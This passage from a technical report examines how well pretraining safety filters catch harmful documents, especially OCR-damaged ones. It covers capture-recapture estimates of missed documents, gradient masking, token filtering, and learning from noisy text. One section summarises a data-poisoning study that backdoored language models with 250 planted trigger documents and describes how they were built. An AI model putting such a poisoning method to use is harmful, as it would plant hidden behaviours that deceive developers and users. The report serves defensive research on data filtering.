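The calculation assumes the readers recognise every harmful document. If they recognise only 80 per cent, the bound for 3,000 documents rises from 410,000 to about 510,000. They also need to read the original pages rather than the extracted text.

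A random sample also contains few damaged documents. If 2 per cent of the corpus is damaged, a sample of 3,000 will include about 60 damaged documents, and finding nothing harmful in those 60 only limits the harmful share of damaged documents to about 5 per cent. Sampling damaged documents separately gives a tighter limit. This corpus would contain 8.2 million of them, and finding nothing harmful in a sample of 3,000 would limit the number of harmful ones to about 8,200.

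Sampling damaged text separately requires a way to identify it, such as the OCR-error detectors described earlier, and any damaged documents the detector misses stay in the main group. Sampling the documents with the highest harm scores takes less work and will find ordinary harmful documents that the filter narrowly missed. It is unsuitable for damaged text, because the damage may have pushed a harmful document's score close to zero.

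### Comparing two extractions

Another method is to extract the same documents twice, for example once from the text layer and once with OCR, and run the same safety filter on both versions. Auditors can then estimate the total number of harmful documents from how many the filter flags in both versions, just as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch in both of two rounds of trapping.

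Suppose the filter flags 800 harmful documents in the first extraction and 900 in the second, and 720 of them are the same:

| | Flagged in second | Not flagged in second |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in first | 720 | 80 |
| Not flagged in first | 180 | ? |

Of the 900 documents caught in the second extraction, the filter also caught 720, or 80 per cent, in the first. If that rate holds for all the harmful documents, the 800 caught in the first extraction are 80 per cent of the total:

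estimated total = 800 × 900 ÷ 720 = 1,000

The filter caught 980 different documents across the two extractions, so it missed an estimated 20 in both. Given random variation, the number of misses would be between about 10 and 30.

The estimate depends on the errors being independent, meaning that a document missed in one extraction is no more likely than any other to be missed in the second. In practice, the errors won't be independent. A faded scan is hard for any OCR program to read, and it probably has a poor text layer too. If Common Crawl truncated the file, both extractions lack the same pages. Both versions also go through the same filter, which will miss a dangerous subject it was never trained to recognise, however good the text is.

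Add 200 harmful documents of this kind, which the filter can't catch in either version. The table doesn't change, because none of the 200 appears in it, and the estimate is still 1,000. The true total is 1,200, and the filter has missed 220 documents in both versions instead of 20. In general:

estimated total = true total × (r₁ × r₂) ÷ r₁₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the filter's recall on each extraction and r₁₂ is the share of harmful documents that it catches in both. With independent errors, r₁₂ equals r₁ × r₂ and the estimate is right. With shared errors, r₁₂ is larger and the estimate is too low. In this example, r₁ is 0.667, r₂ is 0.75 and r₁₂ is 0.6, so the estimate is five-sixths of the true total.

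False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If each extraction also produced 50 false alarms of its own, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to about 1,120. Someone therefore has to check the flagged documents first and count only the harmful ones.

The method can be far off when the two detectors flag different kinds of text, as Stranisci and Hardmeier's results show. Their three toxicity classifiers flagged 459, 2,155 and 2,649 sentences. Applying the same formula to each pair gives estimated totals of about 2,400, 3,400 and 6,000 toxic sentences in the same text. The highest estimate comes from the two classifiers that agreed least, probably because they flagged different kinds of sentences and produced different false positives. Using one filter on two extractions avoids most of this problem.

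A developer also has to match the two versions of each document by file or web address, since the text will rarely be identical. Elazar and colleagues found no exact matches between S2ORC and peS2o, although peS2o is a cleaned copy of S2ORC, because the two corpora format the papers' sections differently. Existing PDF corpora don't always include a second version to compare. In FinePDFs, for instance, each PDF went through either OCR or a layout pipeline.

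A random sample of the unflagged documents would hardly help to check the estimate. In a corpus of 410 million documents, a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly include no misses, whether there were 20 or 220 in total. If an error detector narrowed the search to 50,000 documents badly damaged in both extractions, and all the misses were among them, a sample of 3,000 from those would contain about one of the 20 misses, or about 13 of the 220.

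## What a model learns from documents the filter missed

The effect of the documents a filter misses depends on how many there are and how much the model learns from each one. Experiments on imperfect filtering have mostly varied the number of missed documents, using clean text. Other experiments have trained models on noisy text without a safety filter. None of the experiments described here combined the two, so the effect of missed damaged documents has to be inferred from separate results.

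### A bilingual test of imperfect filtering

Shilov and colleagues measured how quickly filtering loses its effect as the filter misses more documents, using Spanish as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, in English and in a Spanish translation. They wanted the model to learn English but not Spanish.

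The researchers knew the language of every story, so they could set the miss rate exactly. They left a chosen share of the Spanish stories in the training data, removed the rest, and measured the model's loss on Spanish text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so a high Spanish loss means the filtering worked.

With ordinary filtering, the model's loss on Spanish text dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stayed in the training data. A filter that caught 99 per cent of the Spanish was worse than a perfect filter at keeping the model from learning the language.

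One per cent still came to about 7 million tokens here, because Spanish made up roughly half the corpus. Real corpora contain a far smaller share of dangerous material but are far bigger. If one token in 1,000 were harmful in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a filter with 98 per cent recall would miss 200 million harmful tokens. Estimating how much a model will learn therefore requires knowing the amount of harmful text as well as the filter's recall.

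### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates misses better, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). It lets the model learn the unwanted material but steers that learning into a few parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. It relies on gradients, the numbers that tell the training algorithm how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. The steps are:

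1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted material. In the bilingual model this was one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units, which process each token separately.
2. On text labelled as unwanted, the algorithm computes all the gradients but sets those of the ordinary parameters to zero, so only the reserved parameters change. (In the bilingual test, the vectors that represent tokens could change too.)
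3. On text confidently labelled as harmless, the algorithm switches the reserved parameters off, and the model learns to do without them.
4. On unlabelled text, which includes the misses, training is normal and can change any parameter.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Missed documents enter at step 4, where nothing confines their updates to the reserved parameters. But by then those parameters have specialised in Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish still mostly changes them. To check this, the researchers turned off all the masking and compared the gradients from Spanish and English test stories. The Spanish stories produced much larger relative changes in the reserved parameters.

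In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, the model kept 0.7 per cent of what it could have learned from the unlabelled text. The figure stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

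SGTM makes training less efficient. When 1 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained with SGTM finished about as good at English as a model trained with ordinary filtering was after 80 per cent of its training.

A second experiment had more realistic errors. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. A classifier gave each article one topic, so an article labelled as medicine could still teach some biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the loss of ability as a compute penalty, meaning how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

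| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

An unfiltered model would need 5 per cent of its normal compute to match the weakly filtered model's performance on biology, and 1 per cent to match SGTM's. The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the compute saved on biology for other topics. Elsewhere in the paper, the general penalty for SGTM is 6 per cent.

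The SGTM and strictly filtered models were also slow to relearn the removed biology. When retrained on it, each took 350 steps to catch up with the unfiltered model, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones and too small for a test such as WMDP to give meaningful results, so the experiments measured loss rather than dangerous abilities. The unlabelled Spanish was also a random sample of the same stories as the labelled Spanish, whereas a garbled manual may look quite unlike the clean manuals that trained the reserved parameters. The experiments didn't test that case. If the model still recognises the manual's subject, SGTM should confine much of what it learns to the reserved parameters, but if the model processes the manual as a different kind of text, more of that learning may end up in the ordinary parameters.

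### Flipped labels and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford studied token-level filtering errors. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to filter out medical content. Their token filter excluded medical tokens from the loss. One version left those tokens visible as context, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

An unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the compute to match the medical ability of the largest model trained with document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth to match that of the largest model trained with token replacement. One likely reason for the gap is that a document filter keeps medical sentences on pages that are mostly about something else.

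Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size and found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument by Shilov and colleagues that larger models need more accurate filters because they learn from fewer examples. A large filtered model can be further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a small one is and still know more medicine than the small one. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses.

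To test the effect of bad labels, they took the output of their best token classifier, which already disagreed with the reference labels 11 per cent of the time, and flipped labels at random. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the share of labels flipped is r, the new error rate is:

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

If a filter labels 89 per cent of tokens correctly, flipping 5 per cent of its labels raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 per cent. In models of up to 521 million parameters, small increases like this made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less once the error rate was high. Flipping labels made the filter remove more harmless tokens as well as miss more harmful ones, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of misses.

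Rathi and Radford found that a low enough threshold can make up for a poor classifier if the language model is large enough. This is partly an extrapolation, because they varied the threshold only on their best classifier. Lowering the threshold also works only if the classifier scores missed text higher than most harmless text. A slightly misspelt manual may meet that condition, but one in which every letter has been shifted may score no higher than a page of computer code, in which case no practical threshold would separate the two.

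Randomly flipped labels are also a poor model of extraction damage because they spread the filter's misses across topics, while extraction damage can concentrate them in one. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 harmful documents, 50 on each of 20 techniques, and the filter misses 5 per cent. Random misses would leave two or three documents on each technique. But if all the documents on one technique are old scans that the filter can't read, it may miss those 50 and catch everything else. Recall is 95 per cent in both cases, but in the second the model gets all 50 documents on one technique, and its score on a test covering all 20 would barely change.

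### Why planted triggers are a special case

The best-known evidence that a few documents can affect a model comes from deliberate attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in their training data. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. They aimed to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

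Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, while 100 were not enough. Those 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. The largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The result again depended on the number of planted examples when the researchers taught an existing model to switch from English to German. The switching faded slowly during further training on clean text.

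The result is a reason to report the number of missed documents as well as the percentage. It doesn't follow that 250 missed manuals would teach a model to make a weapon. The planted documents all taught one association, between a trigger and gibberish, and producing gibberish takes no skill. An attacker can also choose a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains, so little in the clean data contradicts the association. A manual contains many separate facts, each of which may appear only once, and using them takes skills that the model must have learned elsewhere.

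Souly and colleagues also put their documents directly into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how easily such documents would get through a real pipeline. A perplexity filter might well have caught hundreds of random tokens in a row.

### Knowledge that got past real filters

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, is an early case of a model learning something its developers had tried to filter out. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the model could translate a little French, even though OpenAI had removed non-English web pages from its training data. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French to English and 5 from English to French. The best system trained without translated examples at the time scored 33.5 from French to English.

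A language detector then found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte corpus, or 0.025 per cent. Some of it was in English pages that quoted and explained a French phrase, such as one that gives "parfum" as the French for "perfume". The page-level filter kept these pages, as intended, because they were in English. Rathi and Radford cite this case as a reason to filter tokens, since a token filter might have removed the phrases.

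GPT-2's French shows that a model can learn a usable skill from fragments that make up a tiny share of its training text. It is only partial evidence about damaged text, because the French fragments were intact and many came with a translation, which made them close to ideal for learning. GPT-2's scores were also low.

In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) looked for the same effect in other models. They estimated that six supposedly English corpora each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens, always under 1 per cent of the total. C4 contained some even though its builders had used a classifier to exclude other languages.

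Researchers tested how well English models could label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in about 50 languages. The encoder RoBERTa tended to do better in languages with more text in its training data, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 (1 would be a perfect correlation). For T5, a model trained on C4, the correlation was only 0.13. One reason was that T5's tokeniser replaced many unfamiliar characters with a single "unknown" marker, so the model never received them. GPT-2's tokeniser can represent any string of characters, including mojibake and Base64, so a model with that kind of tokeniser could at least potentially learn from such text.

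However, a model's skill in a filtered language need not come from text the filter missed. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examined models trained separately on single languages and found that they represented their different languages in similar ways. An audit of their training data found roughly 1 megabyte of stray English in a 1,000-megabyte corpus, too little to explain the similarity, although in one smaller language, Swahili, 1.54 per cent of lines were English. The audit labelled whole lines, so it could have missed short English phrases inside them. Some of the French in GPT-2's training data appeared as short phrases within lines.

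A little exposure can still have an effect. *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models* (2023) describes a model trained on Dutch and then on English. After fewer than a million tokens of English, the grammar of a sentence in one language influenced the model's predictions in the other. This makes it more likely that a model could use facts from a transliterated manual that an English filter missed, provided it had learned the language in that script from enough other text. The evidence is limited because Dutch and English are closely related and grammar is not technical knowledge.

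*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. A classifier based on short runs of words was meant to remove anything later, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger model also learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

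The developers name wrongly dated documents and modern introductions in old books as possible sources. They don't report how many documents the classifier missed or whether OCR errors hid any of them. Garbled names could have caused a classifier of this type to miss documents, but it could also have missed an error-free modern introduction in an old book, because it judged whole documents.

### Training on noisy text

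The same project provides the most direct measurement of how much OCR damage slows learning. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and compared them on 63 tests:

| Training text | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| Human transcription | 100% |
| OCR with simple automatic cleaning | 68% |
| Raw OCR | 30% |

They describe the last figure as 30 per cent of the performance for a given amount of compute, but give no formula. Some of the OCR was very bad. In a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "City" has become "Cit4" and stray symbols break up many words. The models still learned something from text like this, and simple cleaning more than doubled the efficiency.

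*An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022) also found a large effect. The study trained pairs of identical models on OCR and hand-corrected versions of texts in four languages, then compared which words each model treated as similar. Results worsened sharply as OCR quality fell, and BERT-type encoders often handled the errors worse than simpler word-vector models. The study did not measure how many facts the models had learned.

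In both experiments, the OCR models trained on OCR text throughout. A commercial model also trains on trillions of tokens of mostly readable text, from which it can learn that "tbe" probably means "the", so it may learn more from a damaged manual than a figure of 30 per cent suggests. But general tests don't measure whether a model has learned an exact temperature or quantity, which a single wrong digit can spoil.

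A model that has already had a lot of training seems less sensitive to ordinary extraction faults. *olmOCR* (2025) describes an experiment that continued training a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from academic PDFs. One copy received text extracted by an older tool, Grobid, and the other received text extracted by olmOCR from the same PDFs. The copy trained on olmOCR's text scored 1.3 percentage points higher on average on the benchmarks. The small difference suggests that most of what the benchmarks measure survived the older extraction or didn't depend on these papers.

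A model learns almost nothing from text with no pattern. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on web text mixed with random tokens. When noise made up 5 per cent of the data, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2 per cent, and with 20 per cent noise it rose by about 1 per cent. The loss on the noise fell very slowly, because there was hardly anything to learn.

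Ru and colleagues also tried noise whose token numbers clustered around one value, and the model predicted it better than the more random noise. So a model can learn whatever regularity the noise has. Text like "7KH HIILFLHQW" should therefore be easier to learn than Base64, which encodes the same word differently depending on its position. They tested neither kind of text, and their result doesn't show how much of either a large model would need before it could extract facts.

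### How well current models read damaged text

A model's ability to read damaged text in a prompt gives some idea of what it could learn from such text in training. *CroissantMiner* (2026) describes a system that extracts information about datasets from scientific papers. Its developers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the text of 30 papers, extracted with three different tools, one of which flattens tables and figures into plain lines. The choice of tool made little difference to accuracy, so losing the layout did not matter much for this task.

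One exception was a 2009 report in an old type of font. The extraction tool Docling, on its default settings, turned the report's letters into the wrong characters, and Sonnet 4.6 refused to process the result. The model may still have been able to decode the text, and a model can't refuse a document during pretraining.

*See the Text* reports falling scores on misspelt MMLU questions, which suggests that spelling errors can do more harm than lost layout. A model with a garbled page in its prompt can compare distant passages and reason about what a word should be, but in pretraining it has to store the information in its parameters, often after a single pass over the page.

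### Do clean copies make damaged ones unimportant?

Damaged documents matter more once a corpus has been filtered. In an unfiltered corpus, a garbled copy adds little to what a model can learn from ten clean copies of the same facts, but a safety filter removes the clean copies. The better the filter works on clean text, the larger the share of the remaining harmful material that is damaged.

The learning efficiencies from *Introducing talkie* allow a rough estimate. In the earlier example, the filter missed 19 clean harmful documents and 50 damaged ones. If a damaged document teaches a fraction e as much as a clean one, the misses are together worth:

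missed clean documents + e × missed damaged documents

| Value of e | Misses, counted as clean documents | Share due to damaged documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing learnable) | 19 | 0% |
| 0.30 (raw OCR) | 34 | 44% |
| 0.68 (cleaned OCR) | 53 | 64% |
| 1 (no loss) | 69 | 72% |

Even at the raw OCR rate, damaged documents account for nearly half of what the model could learn from the documents the filter missed. If the developer improved recall on clean text from 98 to 99.8 per cent, the filter would miss only about two clean documents, and the damaged share would rise to almost 90 per cent. These figures assume that the filter misses every damaged document and that general learning efficiency applies to dangerous facts. Nobody has measured either.

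The argument from clean copies is stronger when the same facts also appear in documents the developer chooses to keep, such as ordinary chemistry textbooks. A damaged manual then adds mainly what the textbooks leave out. But the textbooks can also make the manual easier to learn from, because a model that has learned the vocabulary from clean text can more easily recover "firefly luciferase" from "re y luciferase", although it can't recover a missing temperature that way.

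A model can partly recover the correct text of a document from several damaged copies. Suppose OCR has a 20 per cent chance of getting a particular quantity wrong in each copy, independently of the others. The majority of five copies is then right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a single copy, and a model trained on all five would tend to favour the most common version. This works only if the copies come from separate scans. If five websites host the same badly extracted file, all five copies contain the same mistake, and the model is more likely to learn the wrong quantity.
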